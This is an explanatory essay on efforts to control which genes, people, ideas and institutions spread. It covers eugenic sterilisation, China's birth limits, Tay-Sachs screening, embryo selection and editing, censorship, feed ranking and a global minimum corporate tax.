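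*Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* describes a teenage girl who told a religious leader in 1928 that a relative had repeatedly raped her. The leader did not believe her, and the Utah State Hospital diagnosed her as a "moron" and sterilised her. Forty-five years later, a teenage boy at another Utah institution learned that staff had scheduled him for sterilisation. He wanted children and at first objected violently, but came to see that he could do little to prevent it.

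A 1933 law in Nazi Germany set up special courts that could order sterilisation for schizophrenia, epilepsy, inherited deafness or blindness, "congenital feeblemindedness" and alcoholism. In 1939 the regime began killing disabled patients. *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists* recounts that a psychiatrist and a lawyer had proposed "the destruction of life unworthy of life" in 1920. Sweden, a democracy, let doctors sterilise patients without their consent from 1935 to 1975.

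| Country | Period | People sterilised (approximate) | Compared with the population in mid-period |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 to the 1970s | over 60,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Germany | 1934–1945 | 400,000 | 1 in 170 |
| Sweden | 1935–1975 | 63,000 | 1 in 110 |

The Swedish total includes people who asked for the operation, and others who agreed to it in order to get an abortion or leave an institution. Britain never passed such a law. Parliament rejected a bill for voluntary sterilisation in 1931, and the government did not act when an official committee later recommended one.

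Sterilisation without proper consent continued after the sterilisation laws ended. *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation* cites an investigation which found that doctors had sterilised at least 144 women in California prisons this way between 2005 and 2012. One of the doctors said the operations were cheap compared with the welfare payments they saved.

### The arithmetic of a rare gene

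Eugenics also failed on its own terms, and a short calculation shows one reason. Everyone has two copies of most genes. A recessive condition appears only in people whose copies are both faulty, while people with one faulty copy are healthy carriers. Let q be the share of all copies that are faulty, and let p = 1 − q. If people choose partners at random with respect to the gene, then p² of them have no faulty copy, 2pq are carriers and q² are affected. Suppose that a state prevents every affected person from having children. The next generation then descends only from the other two groups, and the faulty share becomes

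q′ = pq / (p² + 2pq) = q / (1 + q)

It follows that 1/q′ = 1/q + 1, so the reciprocal of the gene's frequency rises by exactly one in each generation. The number of generations needed to bring the frequency from q₀ down to q_t is therefore

t = 1/q_t − 1/q₀

Reducing the frequency of a faulty gene copy from 1 percent to 0.5 percent takes 100 generations, or about 3,000 years. Progress is slow because healthy carriers have 99 percent of the faulty copies, and the policy does not stop them from having children.

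| People affected at the start | Gene frequency | Share of faulty copies in affected people | Fall in affected births after one generation | Generations to halve the gene frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 10% | 17% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1,000 |

New mutations also prevent selection from eliminating the faulty copies. If one healthy copy in 100,000 mutates in each generation, their frequency stops falling at about 0.3 percent, where new faulty copies replace the ones that selection removes.

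A dominant condition, such as Huntington's disease, can be caused by a single faulty copy of a gene. A state that stopped everyone with the faulty copy from having children would end nearly all inherited cases within a generation. But the symptoms of Huntington's usually appear in middle age, after most people have had their children. Huxley's administrator had a similar problem, because he could not tell from children what kind of citizens they would become.

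The Cambridge geneticist R. C. Punnett used the recessive calculation against the eugenicists of his day. Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021) recount in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* that Punnett assumed feeblemindedness was recessive and affected 3 Americans in 1,000. On those assumptions, reducing it to 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years. R. A. Fisher, who supported voluntary sterilisation, answered in 1924 with the same mathematics. If 1 percent of people were affected, one generation of selection would cut that figure by 17 percent, which Fisher thought well worthwhile. He added that feeblemindedness probably had several genetic causes, and that affected people tended to marry each other, so the policy would reach more of the faulty copies.

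Fisher was right that the condition was not a single recessive trait, but sterilisation would still have had little effect on a trait influenced by many genes. Suppose that a state sterilises the lowest-scoring 1 percent on some test, and that half the variation in scores is heritable. The average score of the remaining parents is 0.027 standard deviations higher, and their children inherit half of that gain, or about 0.2 points per generation on an IQ scale. Better schools or nutrition could easily raise scores more without harming anyone.

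Asylum doctors could see part of the problem without mathematics. *Defective data* quotes Frank Gill, the superintendent of a Lancashire institution, who reported in 1930 that very few of the parents of 2,500 inmates were "certifiable defectives". Most of the parents were self-supporting people whom no sterilisation law would cover.

Nazi Germany came closest to fully testing whether preventing people with a disorder from having children makes it less common. The psychiatrist E. Fuller Torrey and a colleague estimated in 2010 that the Nazis sterilised or killed at least 220,000 people with schizophrenia, about three quarters or more of all those in the country. After the war, the rate of new cases was, if anything, unexpectedly high. Changes in diagnosis and population make the comparison rough, but it provides no evidence that the sterilisations and killings achieved even their stated purpose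 of eradicating schizophrenia.

*Eugenics and the Genetics Society* reports that recent historical research has challenged the view that better genetics put an end to eugenics. Twenty-three leading geneticists, several of them on the political left, signed a manifesto in 1939 in which they looked forward to raising the whole population nearly to the level of its most gifted members. The calculation that eugenics is inefficient applies to methods that can identify only affected people. Modern laboratories can also identify carriers, so people who oppose eugenics only because it was inefficient may no longer have grounds to object.

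### China's birth limits

China's government tried to control how many children people had, and focused less on who had them. Its "later, longer, fewer" policy, formally announced in 1973, set minimum ages for marriage, required intervals between births, and limited couples to two children in cities and three in the countryside. In 1979 the government introduced the one-child policy to keep the population below 1.2 billion in 2000.

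*Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) describes how officials enforced the policy. In "shock drives" from 1980 to 1983, they had doctors insert contraceptive devices in women after a first birth, sterilise couples after a second and abort third pregnancies. Parents of one child could get an allowance, better housing and easier access to schools. Parents who exceeded the quota could lose 10 to 20 percent of their wages for 3 to 14 years. In rural areas, they could be fined much of a year's income. *Navigating identity* explains that when some families could not pay, officials denied the child a *hukou*, the registration that gives access to healthcare, public schools and marriage.

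Rural resistance soon forced concessions. By the end of 1989, 18 provinces allowed rural couples whose first child was a girl to have a second after waiting several years. Ethnic minorities, couples in dangerous jobs and parents who were themselves only children could also qualify for exemptions. The state raised the limit to two children for everyone in 2015 and to three in 2021.

A quota that gave every couple exactly one child would leave no differences in family size for selection to act on, much like the rule that every workshop must found two successors. China's policy aimed to limit numbers, but its exemptions favoured rural and minority families. Many parents wanted a son, and some used ultrasound and abortion to make sure that their one permitted child was a boy. Although no official had chosen this result, there were nearly 120 male births for every 100 female ones at the worst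 point, compared with a normal figure of about 105.

### How many births did the limits prevent?

Gietel-Basten and colleagues estimated the effects of China's birth policies by comparing the country after each policy began with a "synthetic China", a weighted average of other countries chosen to match China's earlier fertility, schooling, income and life expectancy. They estimated that the 1973 policy had reduced the population by about 85 million by the end of the decade, while the 1979 one-child policy had no statistically significant effect. The synthetic China without one-child limits ended up with 70 million fewer people than the real one. A popular estimate that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births assumes that fertility would otherwise have stayed at its earlier, higher level.

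Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, finds it implausible that the 1979 policy had little effect on fertility. Doctors sterilised nearly a quarter of Chinese women in the early 1980s, and the abortion rate doubled. The policy had been judged against a "synthetic China", a weighted average of other countries, and three quarters of the weight went to South Korea, which was developing exceptionally fast. Missing data had also excluded 123 countries, where women had on average over one child more than in the 64 countries that remained. Goodkind argues that fertility would have rebounded in the 1980s because couples had been putting off children they wanted, and because the end of collective farming left parents more dependent on their children in old age. He estimates that without any of its birth limits, China would have had well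 over half a billion more people by 2017.

The objection about South Korea is strong. South Korea had a comprehensive family planning programme of its own, so it cannot show what would have happened in a country without one. But Goodkind's estimate for the one-child years also depends heavily on one small, unusual neighbour, because it relies on a rebound to four children per woman, a figure he takes from Taiwan. Both sides accept that fertility fell most steeply in the 1970s, under the milder rules. It dropped from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.8 in 1979, then did not clearly decline further during the 1980s.

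The one-child limits probably prevented some births in that decade, since parents in areas with double the usual fines had 0.3 to 0.4 fewer children. Nobody can say with confidence how many they prevented nationally. The harms are much easier to establish, and include forced abortions and sterilisations, children without legal papers, and parents who lost their only child when it was too late to have another.

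### Why raising births has proved harder

China's leaders now want more babies. Business Today's *China records 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025* gives the recent figures.

| Year | Births (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 10.62 |
| 2022 | 9.56 |
| 2023 | 9.02 |
| 2024 | 9.54 |
| 2025 | 7.92 |

China's birth rate in 2025 was the lowest since the Communists took power in 1949, and AP's *China’s population falls again as births drop to lowest rate* (2026) reports expert estimates of about one child per woman. The government had introduced a subsidy of 3,600 yuan (about 530 dollars) a year for each child under three. By August 2026, more than 25 million children had received that year's payment, according to Xinhua's *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services* (2026). In January 2026 the state put a 13 percent tax on contraceptives. The Telegraph India's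 *China birthrate hits record low again despite aggressive push to boost fertility* (2026) quotes a 28-year-old man who said he would keep buying condoms despite the tax.

The 2025 figure is not a fair test of the subsidy, because most of that year's babies were conceived before it could influence their parents. The year of the snake, which many Chinese parents consider unlucky, may also have reduced births. But the payments look small. A child who qualifies for all three years brings the family 10,800 yuan, while parents face two decades of housing costs, education costs and lost earnings. Xinhua's *China distributes childcare subsidies to over 25 million babies in 2026* (2026) puts the cost of the scheme at about 110 billion yuan in 2026, so payments ten times as large would cost over a trillion yuan.

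China's difficulty in raising births is only partly about money. In the 1970s, parents in many countries were coming to want smaller families as child deaths fell and schooling spread, so the Chinese state was pushing for a change that was already under way. Now it is trying to reverse that change. Births would also fall for a time even if each woman had as many children as before, because the small generations born under the one-child policy are now reaching the age of parenthood.

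Force also works less well for raising birth rates than for lowering them. To prevent a birth, an official can arrange an operation that takes an afternoon, but raising a child takes years of willing effort. Romania's dictatorship banned most abortions in 1966 and restricted contraception, and fertility almost doubled the next year, from 1.9 children per woman to 3.7. Fertility then fell steadily as people found ways around the law, and many women died from illegal abortions.

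The weak response to looser limits suggests that by 2015 the law was stopping few couples from having as many children as they wanted. That agrees with Gietel-Basten and colleagues' conclusion but does not settle their dispute with Goodkind about the 1980s, when Chinese families were poorer and more rural. A policy can also change how many children people want, since adults who grew up as only children, among other only children, may think it normal to have one child and strange to have three.

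### Screening for Tay-Sachs

The most successful attempt to control an inherited condition, Tay-Sachs disease, involved almost no coercion. The disease is recessive, has no effective treatment, and usually kills children before age five. *Next-generation carrier screening* reports that about 1 in 30 Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestors lived in central and eastern Europe, carries the gene. If couples form at random, both partners are carriers in 1 couple in 900, and on average a quarter of their children have the disease. That gives 1 birth in 3,600, close to the observed rate of about 1 in 3,000.

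Carriers have less of the enzyme the gene produces, so doctors could identify them with a biochemical test. Community screening has since reduced the disease by about 90 percent. A high school programme in Montreal tested 14,844 Jewish students and found 521 carriers. *Genetic Epidemiology and Preventive Healthcare in Multiethnic Societies* reports that virtually all the carriers later remembered their result, had their partners tested, and took up counselling or prenatal diagnosis. A similar programme began in Sydney in 1995, and *Community Genetics screening in a pandemic* reports that affected births have disappeared among the people it tested.

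Prenatal diagnosis prevents an affected birth only if the parents are willing to have an abortion, which many ultra-Orthodox Jews reject. In the 1980s, Rabbi Josef Ekstein, who had lost four children to Tay-Sachs, founded Dor Yeshorim, a programme that tests young people before their families arrange a marriage and keeps the results anonymous. When the families propose a match, they learn only whether the couple is genetically compatible. *Genetics and genomic medicine in Israel* describes this anonymity as one of the main reasons for the programme's success. Nobody becomes known as a carrier, and each carrier has to avoid only about one potential partner in thirty.

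Dor Yeshorim prevents the disease but slightly helps the faulty gene to survive. Without screening, each affected child who dies removes two faulty copies from the population, so the gene's frequency falls slowly from its starting value of 1 in 60. By the earlier formula, it would reach 1 in 160 after 100 generations, and about 1 person in 80 would then be a carrier. If carriers never marry each other, no child dies of the disease, so no faulty copies are removed and the proportion of carriers stays at 1 in 30. The community must therefore keep testing, because if it stopped, the disease would return at its old rate in the next generation.

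This is a weakness only if the goal is to purify the population. Parents want healthy children, and they do not mind a gene that does its carrier no harm. The eugenicists tried to change the gene pool by preventing people from becoming parents, whereas Dor Yeshorim changes who marries whom and lets everyone have children.

The programme still depends on coordination. One person's test is useless unless the prospective partner has also been tested, and matchmaking families ensure this by expecting everyone to take the test. A young person who refused might find it hard to marry, so the programme is not entirely voluntary. The criterion was unusually easy to agree on because almost everyone wants to prevent children from dying of Tay-Sachs. Communities would find it much harder to agree about deafness or short stature.

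### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can test several embryos and choose which one to implant. Clinics have offered such tests for single-gene diseases since the 1990s. Some companies now sell polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic differences to predict complex diseases and traits. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, the American company Nucleus Genomics screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predicts height, eye colour and intelligence.

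A rough formula shows how much such a choice can achieve:

expected gain = i × √(v/2)

Here v is the share of the variation in a trait that the score predicts. Dividing v by 2 accounts for siblings differing less than strangers do. The factor i is how far the best of several embryos tends to exceed their average, about 1.16 for five embryos. The gain is in standard deviations. If a score predicted 5 percent of the variation in IQ, choosing the best of five embryos would add 0.18 standard deviations on average, or nearly 3 points. If one birth in fifty involved such a choice, the national average would rise by less than 0.06 points.

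Real gains are probably smaller, because the scores predict differences within families less well than differences between strangers. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, published in September 2026, found that breast cancer scores usually differed only modestly between embryos from the same parents. Companies sell the screening in the United States, although professional societies have warned that it is not ready for clinics, as *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, suggests that governments consider prohibiting it.

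The founder of Nucleus told CBS News that the "best baby" is different for each parent. That makes embryo selection different from eugenics, in which a state decides what counts as best. It also differs from selection by a jointly chosen criterion, because nobody considers what all the choices add up to. If some parents choose tall children and others choose musical ones, many of their choices will have little combined effect. But when parents want the same thing, they can change a population without any plan, as they did with China's sex ratio.

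Parents could also enter a race. Suppose tall people earn more because employers favour the tallest applicant. Each couple then has a reason to select for height, but if every couple does so, their children end up in the same order as before, and they need more food and perhaps have more back trouble. Like the speed limit for the two civilisations, an agreement not to select for height would leave all the couples better off, whatever else they wanted for their children. Selecting against heart disease is different, because one child's healthy heart doesn't put other children at a disadvantage.

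### Editing embryos

Embryo selection is limited to the embryos that a couple produces, while editing can create a variant that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He Jiankui had altered their CCR5 gene to try to protect them from HIV, which their father had. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that several prominent researchers then called for a moratorium on heritable editing. He Jiankui spent three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

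No global treaty covers genome editing. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* explains that international bodies have issued statements and recommendations, but these are not binding until national governments adopt them. The World Health Organization published a framework in 2021 and recommended a review within three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found that no such review had appeared by the end of 2025.

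Companies are meanwhile preparing for a change in the law. Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments that would create gene-edited babies. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin Genomics in New York is testing editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift the ban. Tie previously co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which had similar aims but closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Another company, Preventive, is doing similar work in San Francisco.

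Selecting embryos is not always enough, as one couple who donated embryos to Origin found. Nicole Ezra has an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel and can lead to cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband got only one embryo without the mutation, and the pregnancy ended in miscarriage. Editing could have made their other embryos usable, but it could also introduce mistakes that their descendants would inherit, and most scientists think it is too early to try.

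The biologist Fyodor Urnov told NPR that such companies are really trying to improve babies, but Tie denies that this is true of Origin. The lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo fears that clinics will open in countries with looser rules. A country can ban clinics at home, but its citizens can still travel abroad and return with edited children, who may later have children of their own.

### The objection from reproductive liberty

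Long before the worst abuses, some people objected that the state should not decide who could have children. *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913), a medical article, accepted the eugenicists' claim that insanity and "feeble-mindedness" were hereditary, but warned that compulsory sterilisation would take away a right "as old as the human race" and compared it with the Spartan practice of leaving deformed babies to die. The American Supreme Court came closer to this view in 1942, when it struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilising repeat offenders and called procreation a basic civil right, though it did not overrule *Buck v. Bell*.

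The objection to coercive control of reproduction rests partly on bodily integrity, since sterilisation and forced abortion both invade someone's body. It also rests on how much children matter to people, and on the likelihood that officials will make mistakes. China's government went from punishing second births to paying for them in less than fifty years. After the policy was reversed, many of the women it had sterilised still could not have the children they wanted.

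Defenders of control can reply that a right to have children need not be a right to have as many as one wants, because other people bear some of the burden. Hardin relied on this point when he argued for mutually agreed coercion. In principle, a limit of two or three children could still let everyone become a parent. But when people break the limit, the state must accept the extra birth, punish a family that includes a blameless child, or force the mother to end her pregnancy. Chinese officials did all three at various times.

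Gentler methods avoid much of the objection. A state can provide information, free contraception or childcare and leave the decision to the parents. Payments are more troubling, since a sum that a rich couple ignores might persuade a poor one to accept sterilisation. Treating reproduction as a question of money can also lead to reasoning like that of the California doctor who compared the price of an operation with the price of welfare.

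Another reply is that parents have no right to cause their child suffering they could easily prevent. This is convincing for Tay-Sachs, whose victims have short and painful lives, but less so for conditions that people live with happily. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out a complication, now called the non-identity problem. A couple who choose a different embryo have a different child, so their choice does not give any child a better life than that child would otherwise have had. Editing an embryo may be different, because the same child could gain from the change or suffer from a mistake.

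Liberty also protects choices that many critics of eugenics dislike. If the state should not tell parents which children to have, it needs a special reason to stop them from choosing an embryo for height. Ishii offers several reasons, including the danger that parents will treat children as products and that people with unfavoured traits will face stigma. These are reasonable grounds for regulating clinics, and enforcing such rules does not require operating on unwilling patients. But Bodmer and colleagues are right to see a fundamental difference between parents who choose for their own family and officials who choose for the good of society.

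The objection is strong largely because humans reproduce through their bodies. A digital mind could copy itself without a pregnancy, so limiting its copying would mean refusing to run a program and would not violate anyone's body. The mind's wish for a successor might still deserve respect.

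## Controlling the spread of ideas and institutions

A society can change its ideas and institutions without interfering with anyone's body, and a publisher can reprint a book that was banned by mistake. But choosing which ideas get copied will achieve little unless the copies resemble the originals, and some critics doubt that they do.

### Copying and rebuilding

In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that one item of culture can cause another very similar one without being copied. For example, one person's laugh can set off a whole room, and every laugh sounds much like the first, but nobody has learned to laugh from the person who started it.

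*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) describes a lecturer who misspells a word. Students write it correctly in their notes because they rebuild the word from what they already know. A child learning the word "red" likewise settles on the shade that human colour vision makes most striking, rather than an average of all the red things adults have pointed out. When many people alter what they receive in the same direction, their versions cluster around one form, called a cultural attractor. A folktale can stay recognisable for centuries even if no teller repeats it accurately, so a custom's survival does not prove that people copy it faithfully.

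Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who built much of the mathematical theory of cultural evolution, accept that individual learners make many mistakes, but argue that a population can preserve a practice its members copy badly, as long as learners consult several people. Suppose that 90 percent of farmers rotate their crops, and that an onlooker has a 10 percent chance of misjudging whether any one farmer does so. If each learner imitates a single farmer, 82 percent of the next generation will rotate crops, and the share will eventually fall to 50 percent. If each learner instead watches five farmers and copies what most of them seem to do, the share will be 96 percent in the next generation and will settle at about 99 percent.

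Henrich and Boyd also argued that strong attractors can help selection, provided there are at least two. For example, people who hear about a god might end up picturing either a person or an impersonal force, because anything in between is hard to remember. Even if a sermon is garbled, each listener arrives at one of these two versions, and the one with the more popular preachers can still become more common. This reply fails if everyone's changes lead to the same version, because selection then has no variation to act on.

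Claidière and Sperber (2024) report in *Cultural Attractors* that both sides now accept that copying and rebuilding each play some part, and argue about which matters more. The answer probably depends on the subject. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, contrasts the violin with blood-letting. Between the tenth and eighteenth centuries, the sound holes of the violin and its ancestors changed from circles to the modern f-shape, in steps small enough that workshop errors could explain them. Makers copied the instruments that sounded better, probably without understanding why those instruments sounded better. When two makers in the early nineteenth century designed violins from scientific principles, their violins sounded worse.

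Many societies came up with blood-letting independently, though it probably did patients more harm than good. In laboratory experiments, people remembered stories about blood-letting better than stories about other treatments, and descriptions of accidental cuts sometimes turned into stories about blood-letting as people retold them. A ruler who banned the practice would have had to keep enforcing the ban, because people would have kept reinventing it.

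### Can companies evolve?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that companies barely evolve, even though, like organisms, they compete, die and occasionally produce offspring. A company's character depends heavily on its leaders, and a chief executive cannot be copied when the company spins off a subsidiary. If each spin-off kept half of what made its parent distinctive, only a sixteenth would be left after four generations. DNA copying makes about one error per hundred million letters, so a useful gene can last long enough for other genes to build on it. Yudkowsky also calculated that a gene with a 3 percent advantage needs 768 generations to spread, whereas companies have had at most ten. Their complicated features must therefore come mainly from human designers, while bankruptcy only removes some of the worse designs.

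Readers of the essay raised two good objections. First, companies copy successful ideas from each other without reproducing, so a practice can evolve even if the companies using it don't. Second, a single round of selection can have enormous effects without producing anything complex. One reader imagined a self-replicating machine whose off-switch stops working, and whose descendants could overrun everything without any further improvement.

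Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to expect competition among companies, by itself, to produce intricate, well-adapted institutions. It is a much weaker reason to think competition won't spread a simple harmful practice, such as dumping waste in a river, because any rival can copy that quickly.

### Which part of the process to control

If people mostly rebuild ideas, limiting the number of copies may have little effect. Claidière and colleagues give invented figures for the word "data", which some English speakers pronounce "dar-ta" and others "day-ta". Each use of either pronunciation leads to five more of the same. But "day-ta" fits English speech better, so each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". With these figures, 86 percent of uses are "day-ta" in the long run.

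Suppose a language academy prefers "dar-ta" and halves the influence of every "day-ta". The approved form then copies itself twice as well as its rival, yet 61 percent of uses are still "day-ta", because people who hear the approved form keep changing it to "day-ta". If the academy instead reduced the four conversions to 0.1, without limiting anybody's speech, the two pronunciations would become equally common.

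To do that, it would have to change whatever makes people prefer one form. Some of these causes are in people's heads, such as speech habits learned in childhood, and others are in their surroundings, such as the kinds of stone available to wall-builders. Schools and tools can change some of them, but no government can change gravity or colour vision. Where change comes mainly from selective copying, as it did for violins, a planner can reward good results without understanding them, much as Muir did with hens.

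In *Unxeroxing culture*, Acerbi argues from this research that if people adapt what they hear to suit themselves, propaganda should be less powerful than many fear, and people may more often be too stubborn than too gullible. Stubbornness protects people from a bad censor, but it also makes it harder for a government to spread a good idea.

### Teaching

Schools reach nearly every child, repeat their lessons for years and correct pupils who get them wrong, so they affect both how many people meet an idea and how those people alter it. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in 2015 that, decades later, Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still more antisemitic than those born before or after them. The effect was strongest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. Indoctrination therefore worked best on children whose neighbours were already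 inclined towards antisemitism, as the theory of attractors would predict.

### What censorship prevents

Censorship reduces the number of people who encounter an idea. China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, including those of the BBC, Reuters and *The New York Times*. In 2015, people in China could get around it with software that was sometimes free and cost at most about 25 dollars a month. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested what would happen if the software were free and easy to get.

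Chen and Yang gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing uncensored internet access for 18 months and compared them with students who had only the censored internet. For four months they also encouraged some students to read foreign news, first with newsletters and then with quizzes that offered small rewards. Their 2018 draft of *The Impact of Media Censorship* reports 1,800 students, while *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports roughly 1,400.

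Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students never used the software, and fewer than 5 percent of those without encouragement used it to read foreign news. Encouraged students went from spending almost no time on the Chinese-language site of *The New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the rewards stopped. By the end, about 23 percent of those newly exposed to foreign news were paying for access themselves. They knew more about censored events, reported about 21 percent less trust in the Chinese government and were more likely to plan to study abroad.

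Chen and Yang doubt that fear had kept the other students away, since small rewards were enough to create a lasting habit. They think students had underestimated how useful uncensored news would be, partly because they had never read any, so censorship had reduced demand for it as well as supply.

News also spread only weakly between students. If one student read about a censored event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. If every informed student had five close contacts and passed on news at this rate, one reader would inform an average of 0.64 others, who would inform about 0.4 more, and the news would reach fewer than two extra people before dying out. With eight contacts, each informed student would inform slightly more than one other, and the news could keep spreading. The real rate may be higher, because Chen and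 Yang could observe only roommates.

In the simulations, censorship remains effective when many more students receive the software, but giving it to all of them along with the encouragement eventually informs the entire student population. Censorship that people can get around can evidently last for years if few try, and then fail quickly if many start to. The experiment covered only young, educated people in one city, so it is weaker evidence of how farmers or factory workers would respond.

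### What a feed selects for

A social media feed can influence what people read without blocking anything. Nobody has time to read every post, so the order of posts largely determines which ones people see and pass on. Many feeds rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, like, reply or share. A post that provokes a reaction reaches more people, some of whom share it further, and writers imitate the posts that did well. Companies chose this ranking because it keeps people on the site, but it also makes engagement the criterion that selects which posts spread.

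A bridging system instead rewards posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose a town has two equally large political groups, the Blues and the Reds. A feed has shown each of four posts to the 100 people most likely to react to it, so the insulting posts have gone mainly to people who enjoy them.

| Post | Blues who liked it | Reds who liked it | Total likes | Average of the two groups' rates |
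|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to the Reds | 54 of 90 (60%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 54 | 30% |
| Insult to the Blues | 0 of 10 (0%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 45 | 25% |
| Flood warning | 20 of 50 (40%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 38 | 38% |
| New bus timetable | 16 of 50 (32%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 31 | 31% |

Ranking the feed by likes puts both insults at the top. Giving the two groups equal weight puts the flood warning first and the bus timetable second. A stricter rule could score each item by the lower of the two groups' rates, which would give both insults a score of zero.

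Community Notes, a system on the social network X, uses a more sophisticated version of the equal-weight rule. Volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The software models each rating as

rating = m + g + h + v × s

- m is the average rating across all notes.
- g is how generous this rater usually is.
- h is how helpful the note is, apart from any political appeal.
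- v is the rater's viewpoint and s is the note's slant. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

The software works out all these values from the pattern of ratings, without asking anyone about politics. If Blues have a viewpoint of +1 and Reds have a viewpoint of −1, the formula attributes the gap between 60 and 0 percent approval to slant, and only the midpoint of 30 percent counts towards h. X displays a note when h is high enough. A platform could also rank posts in its feed by a similar score, though Community Notes does not do this.

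Bridging is appealing because nobody has to decide which opinions are correct. But two groups can agree on something false, or share a prejudice against a third group too small to affect the score. One side may never approve an important truth that embarrasses it. Most proposed notes never gain enough agreement to appear. A feed that used the same rule for everything would probably be calmer, but it could also be slow to spread unpopular ideas that later proved right.

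### A test of a different ranking

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reranked participants' feeds on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign without the company's help. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of hostility towards democracy or the other party, such as support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that showed at least four.

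The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers used the first three to measure how participants felt before any change. In one trial, with 727 people, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for about half the participants, which reduced the number they saw by 91 percent. In a second trial, with 529 people, it added flagged posts to some participants' feeds. One of the researchers told Northeastern University's news site that they removed nothing because they were wary of censorship.

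Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both results were only just statistically significant, with 95 percent intervals of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and 0.2 to 4.8. The researchers equate the changes with roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, but that rise is only about 0.7 degrees a year. The last survey took place the day after the experiment, so the study didn't measure how long the effect lasted. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed with fewer flagged posts, though this difference was gone by the final survey.

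Even so, the result is notable because some larger trials had found no effect. During the 2020 election, researchers switched some Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first, and political hostility did not change. Removing one selection criterion may do little if the remaining posts are just as hostile, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted the hostile posts directly.

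Ranking by engagement may spread hostility mainly by spreading political posts, which complicates the usual complaint that it rewards hostility. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but flagged posts got no more than moderate political ones. About a third of the posts that participants saw were political, and about a third of those were hostile.

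That version also found no significant change in likes, shares or time spent on X. But the trials were too small to rule out a modest loss, which might matter to a platform with close competitors. If a calmer feed held people's attention for slightly less time, each company would have a reason to wait for its rivals to adopt one first. A common rule for all platforms could remove that reason, but somebody would then have to define hostility for a whole country. One of the eight signs was opposition to cooperation between the parties, which a campaigner might defend as a matter of principle.

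### A floor under corporate taxes

Competition between governments can spread rules that most of them would rather not have. In *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, Heylighen and Campbell (1995) compare such competition to a forest in which every tree grows taller to escape its neighbours' shade. The trees get no more light on average, but they are more likely to blow down. Countries that cut corporate taxes to attract the same companies can likewise end up with the same share of business and less revenue.

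In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a remedy through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Multinational groups with annual revenue of at least 750 million euros would pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in every country. If a group paid less somewhere, a "top-up tax" would collect the difference.

Suppose a company reports 100 million euros of profit in a tax haven instead of a country with a 25 percent tax. The table leaves out an allowance for wages and equipment.

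| | Haven collects | Others collect | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haven charges 5%, no minimum | 5 million | 0 | 5 million |
| Haven charges 5%, with the minimum | 5 million | 10 million | 15 million |
| Haven charges 15%, with the minimum | 15 million | 0 | 15 million |

With the minimum in place, the haven gains nothing by charging 5 percent. The company pays 15 million either way, so the haven might as well collect the whole amount through a domestic top-up tax, which takes priority over other countries' top-up taxes. If it doesn't, the country where the company has its headquarters can collect the difference, and if that country declines too, other countries where the company operates can do so. A haven therefore can't shield companies from the minimum by staying out of the agreement.

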